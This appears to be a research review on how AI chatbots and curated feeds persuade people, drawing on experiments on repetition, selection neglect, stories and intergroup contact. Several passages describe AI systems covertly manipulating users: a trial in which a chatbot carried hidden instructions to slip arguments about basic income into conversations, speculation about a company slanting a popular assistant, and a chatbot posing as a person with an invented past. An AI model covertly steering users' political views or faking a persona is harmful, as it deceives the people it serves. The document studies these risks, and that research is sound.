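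Participants in these conversations were poor at inspecting the reasons they were given, an ability that is supposed to make argument easier to resist than curated experience. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

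The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

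Changes in opinion lasted somewhat better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month, and in the experiment by Chen and colleagues 57% remained after five weeks. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. One conversation with an AI can therefore still have a small effect many months later.

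### Voters and candidates

Policy opinions may be easier to move than loyalty to a candidate. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature* study. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai. The model was instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its case to the participant's stated preferences.

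*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. That is well under half the shift the best models produced on policy issues, though the studies differ in several other ways. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later and that experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland gave similar results.

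According to the publisher's summary (Nature Asia, 2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might not carry over to real political settings. Effects in those settings could be larger, because the warning may have put participants on guard, or smaller, because they had also been asked to sit down and listen.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All the experiments so far guaranteed that a persuasive conversation would take place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the subject has to come up by itself. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice input and a daily news digest, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned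 3,160 of them to three groups:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The few who had no view got arguments for or against it at random.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people used the chatbot without the instruction for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

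The hidden instruction told the chatbot to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, and then to add one or two sentences for or against UBI. The chatbot could do this at most once per conversation and was not to bring up UBI if no natural opening arose. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

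The eight weeks ran from 5 August to 28 September 2026, and the final survey from 27 September to 1 October. In the survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI before and after a short conversation with another chatbot. That chatbot openly tried to persuade the third group, while everyone else talked with it about autumn.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
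| When the researchers measured the effect | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |
| Shift in the direction argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in the share of people on the chatbot's side about a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

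The overt conversation had roughly ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. The covert effect was barely statistically significant by the researchers' test, and the change of one percentage point was not significant. Seven weekly surveys, each with a single question about UBI, showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign that one was building.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

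People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person. Four in ten people never encountered it. The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to raise other political subjects, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the service and abortion in 0.04%.

But rarity explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD for the people it reached, which is about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. People who never heard the argument therefore account for a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and something else accounts for the remaining factor of five.

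One likely cause is that the covert arguments were short. The sentences naming UBI totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Timing also favoured the overt chat, because people rated their views immediately after it, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by then. The researchers planned a second survey four weeks later to see how long each effect lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the overt effect had faded to between 36% and 57% of its initial size, as in the earlier studies with follow-ups after about a month, it would have been 0.13 to 0.21 SD, still four to six times the covert effect.

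Some evidence from the trial suggests that the covert effect fades. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a natural opening for UBI in the last day before the survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the last week. People's own behaviour determined which group they were in, so the comparison is only suggestive.

To test whether more exposure would have increased persuasion, Velez and colleagues used people's conversations from before the trial to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but was no more persuaded. This is weak evidence that exposure makes no difference, because the total effect was only 0.034 SD. One additional conversation could be expected to add about 0.03 SD, and the estimate was too imprecise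 to detect that.

The chatbots could persuade people. In a separate paid survey, one conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 SD with one of the trial's two models and 0.82 SD with the other. A test during the four weeks before the trial is more informative about attention. The researchers gave the chatbot a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably, but they also paid participants to discuss social media with it. Views shifted by 0.17 SD compared with a group whose chatbot gave a balanced account, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. The covert slant had about five times as much effect when people had a reason to talk about the subject, although the comparison with UBI is loose because the subjects differed. Argument works only when people give a particular topic sustained attention, which they seldom do in ordinary use of a chatbot.

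A company could tell its chatbot to argue more often or at greater length, but users might mind. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not send detectably fewer messages. Participants rated the overt chatbot 1.55 SD higher than a neutral one on whether it was trying to persuade them.

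Several features of the trial probably made covert persuasion easier than usual, including the choice of an issue on which people held weak opinions and the payments for regular use. Other features made it harder. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. They had also used the service for only a month beforehand, so the trial provides little evidence about a chatbot that someone has trusted for years.

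### Attention as the bottleneck

Before the trial's results came out, Simon had argued that attention would limit AI persuasion. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) makes the same argument using the 2026 US midterm elections, when campaigns had access to persuasive AI and strong reasons to use it.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes AI systems that political campaigns have used to text voters. The systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used the technology even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business expected the technology to be revolutionary, while others thought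 that political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve.

Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. The low reply rate is the bigger problem. Even if every reply had led to a conversation as effective as those with the overt chatbot in the trial, the average effect on the targeted voters would have been 0.017 × 0.36, or about 0.006 SD. That is less than a fifth of the covert chatbot's effect on people who already used it every week. The small share who stayed for an hour is less discouraging than Tadepalli suggests, because conversations of nine to fourteen minutes produced large effects in the experiments.

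His other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Republicans lost badly and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. An advertisement cannot answer questions or supply 37 claims tailored to a conversation, so its failure wouldn't contradict the experiments. An election also has no control group, so if the advertisements had won Republicans half a point, a four-point polling error in the other direction would have hidden it.

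Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations run from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The most common answer to the attention argument is that AI persuasion is so cheap that a low response rate hardly matters. Chen and colleagues estimate that it costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of finding people willing to talk. But if conversations outside a survey had only half the effect measured inside one, the cost would double to $96 to $148, about the same as or more than the $100 estimate for ordinary video advertisements. The people who respond may also be unusually hard to persuade. Velez and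 colleagues note that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose views tend to be the most stable.

Many people start political conversations with AI themselves. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. In a service with 100 million conversations a week, 5.75% would be 5.75 million. These users already give the assistant the attention that campaigns struggle to get, so a company that controlled a popular assistant would be in a much stronger position than a campaign sending texts. However, users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of conversations, and a slant in the others would have to influence people who wanted something else from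 the answer.

### How curation could supply the attention

The eight-week trial tested covert argument, not curation. The chatbot stated claims about UBI that users could read and reject, although they did not know it had been instructed to make them. It did not reorder search results, hide unwelcome news or introduce users to a simulated member of another social group. Velez and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on biased sources could have larger effects. Outsiders might also find biased sourcing harder to detect than a covert argument, which has to appear in the chatbot's replies.

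Tadepalli likewise limits his case to direct communication of information and opinions. He sets aside the possibility that an AI could manipulate the recommendations on a platform it controls.

The trial shows how a platform can put a subject in front of people who never asked about it. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered UBI, so the researchers put a selected economics story at the top of everyone's daily news digest and, a week later, added suggested conversation topics about money and the economy to the home page. Users could ignore both. Over the remaining three weeks, the share of the covert group who had encountered UBI rose to 60%. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that level at the earlier pace would have taken 11 weeks longer.

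The comparison over time had no control group, so something else may have contributed to the rise. All three groups got the same story and suggestions, so the trial cannot show whether these changed anyone's opinion of UBI on their own. The story and suggestions do seem to have changed what people talked about, which the hidden instruction alone had largely not done.

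## Laboratory experiments on repetition, first-hand experience and stories

A system that curates experience can show people the same item repeatedly, give them an unrepresentative sample of cases, lead them into a first-hand experience, or tell them a story. Psychologists and economists have studied these processes in laboratories for decades, mostly without AI. Many of their experiments use trivia, gambles or consumer products, about which people seldom have strong views, so it is often unclear how well the results apply to politics.

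### Repetition and liking

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, each up to 25 times. Participants gave better ratings to the items they had seen more often. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, because participants learned only what the items looked like. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation.

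According to *Headlines win elections*, about ten presentations of an item reliably increase liking for it, but the effect can reverse for some items after 30 or more. One explanation, described in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, is that people first enjoy learning that something is harmless and later get bored with it. In *When twice is better than once*, people came to like items more if other items appeared between the repetitions, as happens automatically in a feed, but not if the repetitions were back to back.

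The effect can extend to votes. In *Headlines win elections*, seeing candidates in fictitious news media changed how people voted, even with 40 trials, a number at which earlier work had found the weakest effects on liking. But the candidates were invented, so participants had no prior opinion of them. *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant but had no effect on unpleasant or very pleasant ones. If the same is true of politicians, repeated exposure would help an unknown candidate but do little for one the viewer already dislikes.

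### Repetition and belief

Repetition also makes statements seem truer, which is known as the illusory truth effect. In an early experiment described in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate the validity of statements, then to rate a mixture of old and new ones two and four weeks later. People rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether or not they were true. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth.

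*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 measurements from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a statement raised its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The size of the effect depended on the type of statement and on what people did when they first saw it.

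| Condition | Effect of repetition on perceived truth (SD) |
|---|---|
| People simply read or heard the statement at first | 0.47 |
| They did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 |
| They judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
| Some cue indicated that it was false | −0.18 |
| It was a news headline | 0.17 |
| More than a week passed before the test | 0.25 |

Warning people before the first exposure that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. The effect was 0.34 SD with the warning and 0.44 SD without it. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect persisted among people who knew the relevant facts or were paid for accuracy. Judging a statement's truth when first seeing it works better, but the protection seems to wear off after about two days.

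Cues that a particular statement is false, especially corrections and sources people know to be unreliable, can reverse the effect. Simple labels made no reliable difference, although this finding rests on only five measurements. None of these cues would help much against a feed that repeats true but unrepresentative claims.

In 361 of the 366 measurements, each person judged both repeated and new statements. In the other five, some people saw only repeated statements and others saw only new ones. The average effect in those five was 0.17 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, so it is uncertain how much repetition adds when people have no unfamiliar claims for comparison, as might happen in a feed devoted to one point of view.

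Repetition affects contested beliefs, but the effects can be small. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, asked 296 Americans to rate how interesting 36 statements were, and then how true those statements and 36 new ones were. Half were conspiracy theories and half were false trivia that people found equally plausible. An earlier study found an effect about four times larger for trivia, but its trivia was more plausible to begin with.

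Repetition raised the average truth rating on a six-point scale from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories and from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia. These increases are about 0.08 and 0.16 SD, relative to the variation between participants, and did not differ significantly in the main analysis. Repeating a conspiracy theory once therefore had less than a quarter of the effect of the overt chatbot conversation about basic income (0.36 SD), though a feed can repeat a claim many times.

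Opposition to a claim doesn't always protect people from the effect of repetition, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports.

*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested how long the illusory truth effect lasts by having people rate statements immediately, a day, a week and a month after first seeing them. Among the 567 people analysed, the effect was present at every interval but shrank as the delay grew. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) showed people trivia up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with diminishing returns, with the largest increase at the second encounter.

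An AI system can easily repeat claims. Krueger and colleagues point out that filter bubbles make people more likely to see similar content again. The system wouldn't have to reuse the same words. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, repeating only the gist of a statement had an effect of 0.63 SD (based on 16 measurements), not significantly different from the 0.36 SD for exact repetition. A language model could write hundreds of paraphrases of one claim and post them from different accounts.

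### Learning from a sample

Someone who reads about ten different burglaries has a sample from which she may estimate how common burglary is, rather than one claim repeated ten times. People respond differently to samples than to stated figures, which psychologists call the description–experience gap.

Ralph Hertwig and colleagues demonstrated the gap in 2004 with choices such as $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. Some participants read the odds. Others pressed two buttons to sample outcomes from each option as often as they liked, then made one choice that counted. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled outcomes. People tend to act as if an unlikely outcome is more likely than it is when they read about it, and less likely than it is when they learn about it from experience.

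One reason is that people stop drawing too soon. This gamble has a 20% chance of paying nothing, but someone who draws seven times has a 58% chance of seeing that outcome at most once. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They concluded that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, though some of it remained when sampling error was practically zero. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found a gap even when the risky option had two equally likely outcomes, so the gap isn't limited to rare events.

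These results give reason to doubt that experience always has more influence than description. A woman who has walked around her city for years without being robbed may underestimate the risk of robbery, and reading the official rate might alarm her more than her own experience does. A feed can have the opposite effect on her estimate by collecting rare events from millions of lives and showing her more robberies in a week than she would otherwise witness in decades.

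Enke tested whether people correct for a filter when they know exactly how it works. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three of these, it added some from the other side. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

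In one round, people who guessed high saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. They could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100, so about 70 each, which makes the best estimate 110. A control group saw a 70 in place of each hidden number and gave an average answer of 109.8. Those who had to infer the hidden numbers gave an average answer of 119.4, about halfway between 110 and the 130 they would get by ignoring the hidden numbers.

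That average includes people who corrected fully and people who ignored the hidden numbers completely. About 60% of participants were best described as one or the other. Feedback on six earlier tasks didn't reduce the error, but an on-screen reminder to consider the hidden numbers roughly halved it. Enke concludes that for many people the hidden numbers never came to mind.

Users of a real feed don't know the rule that selects what they see. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) varied what 186 students knew about such a rule. Each student had a virtual urn in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, each equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, showed the student every red one but only a tenth of the blue ones, and asked which kind of urn it was. Even if only 10% of the balls in the urn were red,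 about 53% of those shown would be red.

| What students knew about the selection | Share of guesses that the urn was 60% red |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31% |
| That the computer hid some draws | 53% |
| Nothing | 57% |

The correct share was about a third. Students who knew the rule corrected for it well, but knowing only that some balls were missing hardly helped. Average confidence rose over the ten rounds in all three groups, and the students who were misled were about as confident as those who knew the rule. A notice telling users that a feed is personalised would put them in roughly the same position as the students who knew only that some balls were missing.

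Real examples can also mislead people who know the examples are biased. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, showed people successful companies whose founders were either all college dropouts or all graduates, then asked them to bet on a new company. The examples shifted participants' bets even though they acknowledged the bias. Penn Engineering's *Success Stories Cause False Beliefs About Success* concludes that explicit awareness of a bias may not stop it from affecting decisions.

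There is much less evidence for political beliefs. Brundage, Little and You (2024), in *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs*, find strong support for selection neglect in the laboratory but few if any direct tests in real political settings. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to distinguish people who ignore a source's bias from people who allow for it but underestimate it. Both groups would end up with distorted beliefs, but reminding them of the bias would help only the first.

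One study they describe suggests that correcting beliefs formed from a skewed sample can change political preferences. In Argentina, people's beliefs about their place in the national income distribution tracked their place in their local one. When researchers told a random selection of them their true national rank, those who had overestimated it favored more redistribution.

Recommenders already select samples, so AI can use this mechanism at scale. The experiments measured beliefs straight away, so they provide little evidence about how long the resulting errors last without further exposure.

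### First-hand experience

Direct experience can affect how firmly people hold an attitude and whether they act on it without changing the attitude itself. In *On the predictive validity of attitudes*, Fazio and Zanna compared people who had formed an attitude through direct experience with people who formed one indirectly. Those with direct experience were more confident in their attitudes and acted more consistently with them.

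A study at Cornell University found the same pattern outside the laboratory. A housing shortage had forced some first-year students into temporary accommodation, and these students acted more consistently with their views about the shortage than students who had only heard about it.

A later meta-analysis of 128 experimental conditions, with 4,598 participants, found that attitudes predict behaviour better when they are stable and easy to recall. Direct experience and frequent repetition of an attitude both make it easier to recall. Attitudes also predicted behaviour better when people were confident in them and had considered information on only one side. Persuasion experiments that measure only opinions could therefore miss differences in behaviour. An argument and an experience could each move someone five points on a survey, yet only the experience might affect whether she joins a protest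 or changes her route home.

Confidence can have this effect even without first-hand experience. In a second experiment, Fazio and Zanna led some people to believe they held their attitudes confidently and others to believe they held them with little confidence. The confident group acted more consistently with their attitudes, however they had formed them. A system might therefore make people readier to act on a view by repeatedly agreeing with them. A selective feed might do the same, since the students in López-Pérez and colleagues' experiment grew more confident as they saw more misleading samples.

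First-hand experience is harder to produce at scale than repetition or a biased sample. A feed can't make its users unemployed or put them on a hospital waiting list. An AI system can steer people towards some experiences and away from others, or simulate an encounter, but this research doesn't show whether people treat a simulated encounter as direct experience. Most of the research also concerns newly formed attitudes. Someone who has supported a party for 30 years already has a stable, accessible attitude, and one new experience would have to compete with it.

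### Stories and respect

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". In an experiment published in 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a girl at a shopping mall. Readers who felt more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that the story implied, for instance that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. This may be partly because people who already sympathise with a story's message find it more absorbing.

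Kurt Braddock and James Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis of experiments found that reading or watching a story had an average correlation of 0.17 with matching beliefs and 0.19 with matching attitudes. These correlations correspond to 0.3 to 0.4 SD, close to the immediate effect of talking with a persuasive chatbot, though the topics and control groups differ. The usual explanation is that people absorbed in a story are less inclined to argue with it. Most laboratory stories take only minutes to read, so the experiments may underestimate the effect of a soap opera or radio drama that people follow for months.

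*Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which people respected political opponents more when those opponents drew on personal experience rather than facts. In one experiment, 177 people read about opponents who based their views on tax, coal or guns either on something they had lived through or on facts they had learned. Participants respected the opponents with personal experience more, by 0.38 SD, and thought them more rational, by 0.51 SD. Yet when the researchers asked 251 people what would make them respect an opponent's opinion, 56% mentioned facts and 21% mentioned personal experience.

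The result held in conversations about guns with 153 people in public places and in a comparison of *New York Times* opinion pieces. It also held when Kubin and colleagues chose especially vivid facts, though the advantage was only about 0.3 SD. Giving facts still earned more respect than giving no reason. Experiences worked best when they were relevant and involved harm, and they had no advantage when people already agreed or disagreed about something non-moral, such as blenders. In transcripts of television interviews, guests who relied more on experiences than facts did not receive significantly more respect overall.

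Kubin and colleagues' pooled estimate for respect is 1.86 SD. This looks much too high, because the group averages they report for individual experiments imply differences of roughly 0.3 to 1 SD.

More importantly, the experiments by Kubin and colleagues show a change in attitudes towards people, not in beliefs about policy, and the researchers explicitly set persuasion aside. A supporter of gun control might think better of someone who bought a gun after a burglary and still want stricter laws. The experiments also measured respect immediately, so they don't show whether it lasts. *Reducing Political Dehumanization by Pairing Facts With Personal Experiences*, a follow-up by Kubin, Gray and von Sikorski, found that journalists and social media users could present facts about guns or climate policy and reduce the dehumanization of opponents by pairing those facts with personal experiences.

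An AI system can produce unlimited stories, but it has no personal experiences to report. That could be a handicap, because opponents in one experiment received an average respect rating of 5.08 if they had suffered harm themselves, 4.66 if a friend or relative had, and 4.21 if they had only read about it. A chatbot could overcome this by posing as a person with an invented past, which would be deception. A feed can select from the true stories its users post, without inventing anything.

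### Comparing argument with experience

The best comparison of the two routes would give one group a slanted set of true cases, give another group an argument based on the same cases, and measure both groups' beliefs immediately and again weeks later. Existing experiments differ from this design in important ways. For example, research on gambles compares experience with a neutral statement of the odds rather than an attempt to persuade.

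*Attitude-Behavior Consistency* compares trying a product with seeing advertisements for it. Attitudes predicted purchases very well when they were based on a trial, but significantly less well when based on advertising. This supports the idea that experience produces attitudes people act on, but it doesn't show which method changed attitudes more, and buying a product is very different from voting.

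Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2020 field experiments come closer to politics. Canvassers spoke to voters about unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. One experiment compared conversations that used only arguments with otherwise identical conversations in which the canvasser and voter also exchanged personal stories without judgement. The conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. Those that included stories reduced hostile attitudes by about 0.08 SD, and the change lasted at least four months.

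In chatbot experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, by contrast, models instructed to use facts and evidence were more persuasive than those instructed to tell stories. One possible reason is that a chatbot can supply far more information than a canvasser at the door. Another is that voters in the canvassing study told their own stories as well as hearing the canvassers'. Neither study tested selection, because in both the speaker was openly trying to persuade.

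The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only how posts were selected. Jason Burton and colleagues first had 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, vote on 72 short argumentative posts about six political and social topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics, saw feeds of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. One of five ranking methods chose the posts, always from the same pool.

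Ranking posts by approval from the reader's own political side produced more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method. Ranking by approval from both sides increased agreement in some cases, and selecting posts expected to improve collective accuracy did improve it. So selecting different posts from the same pool affected contested beliefs. But the posts were arguments, and people gave their answers straight after reading them, so the experiment shows that selection can determine which arguments influence people, not that experience outperforms argument. Participants also gave higher ratings for insight to the personalised feeds that misled them most.

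## Contact between groups, with people and with AI stand-ins

A system that curates experience can also affect whom people meet. A feed can show a Democrat posts by friendly Republicans or by furious ones, and a chatbot can play a fictional Republican. Psychologists call interaction between members of different social groups intergroup contact, and they were studying it long before feeds or chatbots existed.

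In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice if the circumstances are right. His student Thomas Pettigrew later set out four conditions:

- The groups have equal status in the situation.
- They share a goal.
- They have to cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

A sports team with players from both groups and a fair coach meets all four conditions. A rich family and its cleaner may see each other every day without having equal status, the first condition.

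### Smaller estimates from better studies

In 2006 Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies with more than 250,000 people from 38 countries. People who had more contact with a group were less prejudiced against it, by 0.43 standard deviations on average, and 94% of the studies found less prejudice among people with more contact. But most of the studies did not assign contact at random, so the difference may partly arise because people who already like a group are more willing to spend time with its members.

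Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green dealt with this problem in 2019 by including only randomized experiments that measured prejudice some time after the contact. They found 27, with an average effect of 0.39 SD. That average may be too high, because the less precise studies reported larger effects, a typical sign of publication bias. This bias arises when researchers are more likely to write up and publish a striking result than a null one. In the three studies whose researchers had registered an analysis plan in advance, the average effect was only 0.016 SD.

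Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, searched the registries where researchers announce experiments and found results for 41 experiments on contact, with 39,623 participants. He counted only the outcomes that the researchers had named as primary beforehand. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, used a broader sample of 61 papers, registered or not, but excluded online contact.

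| Analysis | Evidence | Average reduction in prejudice (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly not randomized | 0.43 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomized experiments | 0.39 |
| Clochard | 61 papers on randomized in-person contact | 0.29 |
| Clochard | Registered experiments only | 0.15 |
| Lowe | Preregistered, contact combined with something else, such as job training | 0.13 |
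| Lowe | Preregistered, contact alone | 0.08 |

Clochard found that results bunched just above the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that some researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that gave a significant result. One correction for publication bias lowered his average to 0.24 SD, and a cautious correction for selective analysis lowered it to 0.17 SD. Both estimates remained clearly above zero.

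The two analysts also coded the same experiments differently. For 13 experiments that appeared in both datasets, the average effect was 0.04 SD using Lowe's method and 0.12 SD in an earlier version of Clochard's paper. The registered studies are the better guide to what a new programme would do, and they suggest an effect of roughly 0.1 SD. An effect of 0.08 SD is equivalent to raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. Results vary between programmes, and Lowe's model predicts that about three-quarters of future programmes would reduce prejudice and the rest would increase it.

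### Why Allport's conditions are not enough

If Allport was right, experiments that meet his four conditions should have larger effects. Among Lowe's studies, 14 in-person experiments met all four, but their average effect was slightly smaller than that of the whole group. Experiments that met the conditions and lasted at least four hours had an average effect of about 0.05 SD.

In two Norwegian studies, even intensive contact had only narrow or temporary effects on attitudes. The army randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, where they had equal rank, common tasks and officers who enforced cooperation. Recruits who roomed with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In the other study, men who lived with women held more egalitarian attitudes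 afterwards, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

The conditions seem to matter when researchers vary them within one experiment. Lowe randomly assigned Indian cricketers of different castes to play together or against each other. Playing together improved their behaviour towards other castes, while playing against each other had negative effects that he could not measure precisely. In an experiment in Mexico, pairs of political opponents answered trivia questions together. The immediate effects were positive whether or not the partners' answers counted equally towards the reward, but they lasted only when the answers counted equally.

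Almost all researchers say that their experiment meets the conditions, so Clochard asked online volunteers and a language model to rate how well each one did. No experiment got full marks on any condition, and those with stronger common goals had smaller effects. He warns against reading the second result as cause and effect, because researchers might write up an experiment with weak common goals only if it produces a large effect.

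### Warmth towards the person and towards the group

A more serious limit is that people often warm to the individuals they meet without changing their minds about the group. In an experiment in Iraq that Lowe describes, Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian footballers to all-Christian teams or to teams that also included Muslims. Six months after the league ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims than those from all-Christian teams. But Mousa detected no difference away from the pitch in how likely players were to attend a mixed social event, visit a restaurant in Mosul or donate to a mixed charity.

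Lowe found that, within the same experiment, contact had smaller effects on attitudes and behaviour towards the whole group than on outcomes that included the people met. The difference was 0.14 to 0.20 SD, an estimate based on only about a dozen comparisons. Clochard found that contact improved both kinds of outcome.

If Lowe is right, a system that introduced people to pleasant members of another group would change their friendships more than their politics. An AI stand-in might partly avoid this limit if it represents the group from the start. Someone who talks with a chatbot described as a typical Republican has no separate individual to like, and anything she learns is already about Republicans as a group.

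### Paying people who avoid contact

Most contact programmes recruit volunteers, who may not be those with the most to learn. In *Breaking the Bubble*, Blattner and Rasocha (2025) tested whether they are in Brazil, where politics divides people more than race does. Of the more than 5,000 people they surveyed, 40% had nobody from the other side of politics among their five closest contacts, and 25% had nobody of another race.

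The researchers recruited people through advertisements that didn't mention politics, then asked how much money each person would want for a 30-minute video call about politics with an opponent. The average answer was 45 reais (about $8.40), twice what people wanted for the same call with a political ally. 63% expected a conversation with an opponent to end in a hostile confrontation, compared with 9% for an ally. The most hostile people were the most pessimistic and the keenest to avoid the call.

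Everyone then received an offer of 104 reais, about twice the daily minimum wage. Among the people who had named a price at or below the offer, the researchers randomly assigned 848 to have the conversation and 1,019 to watch a video. Most of the videos were about cooking or travel. Before each call, the partners read short profiles of each other that included some political opinions and what made them happy or worried. Nobody moderated the calls. Of those assigned to a conversation, 89% stayed for the full half hour and more than 40% stayed for over an hour.

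Immediately after the conversation, the gap between participants' warmth toward their own side and toward the other side was about 0.4 SD smaller than in the control group. Participants also decided who should receive a real cash payment. Of those who had a conversation, 4% chose a well-off household from their own side over a poor one from the other side, compared with 11% of the control group. The effect on warmth faded considerably in the first weeks and then held steady, while the effect on payments faded less. Both were still detectable after three months.

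The effect was more than twice as large among people with above-average hostility. They enjoyed the conversations slightly less than others did, but they had expected much worse. People randomly matched with a more hostile partner warmed to the other side at least as much as others did, and possibly more. Of the people who had a conversation, 81% said they would like to meet their partner again.

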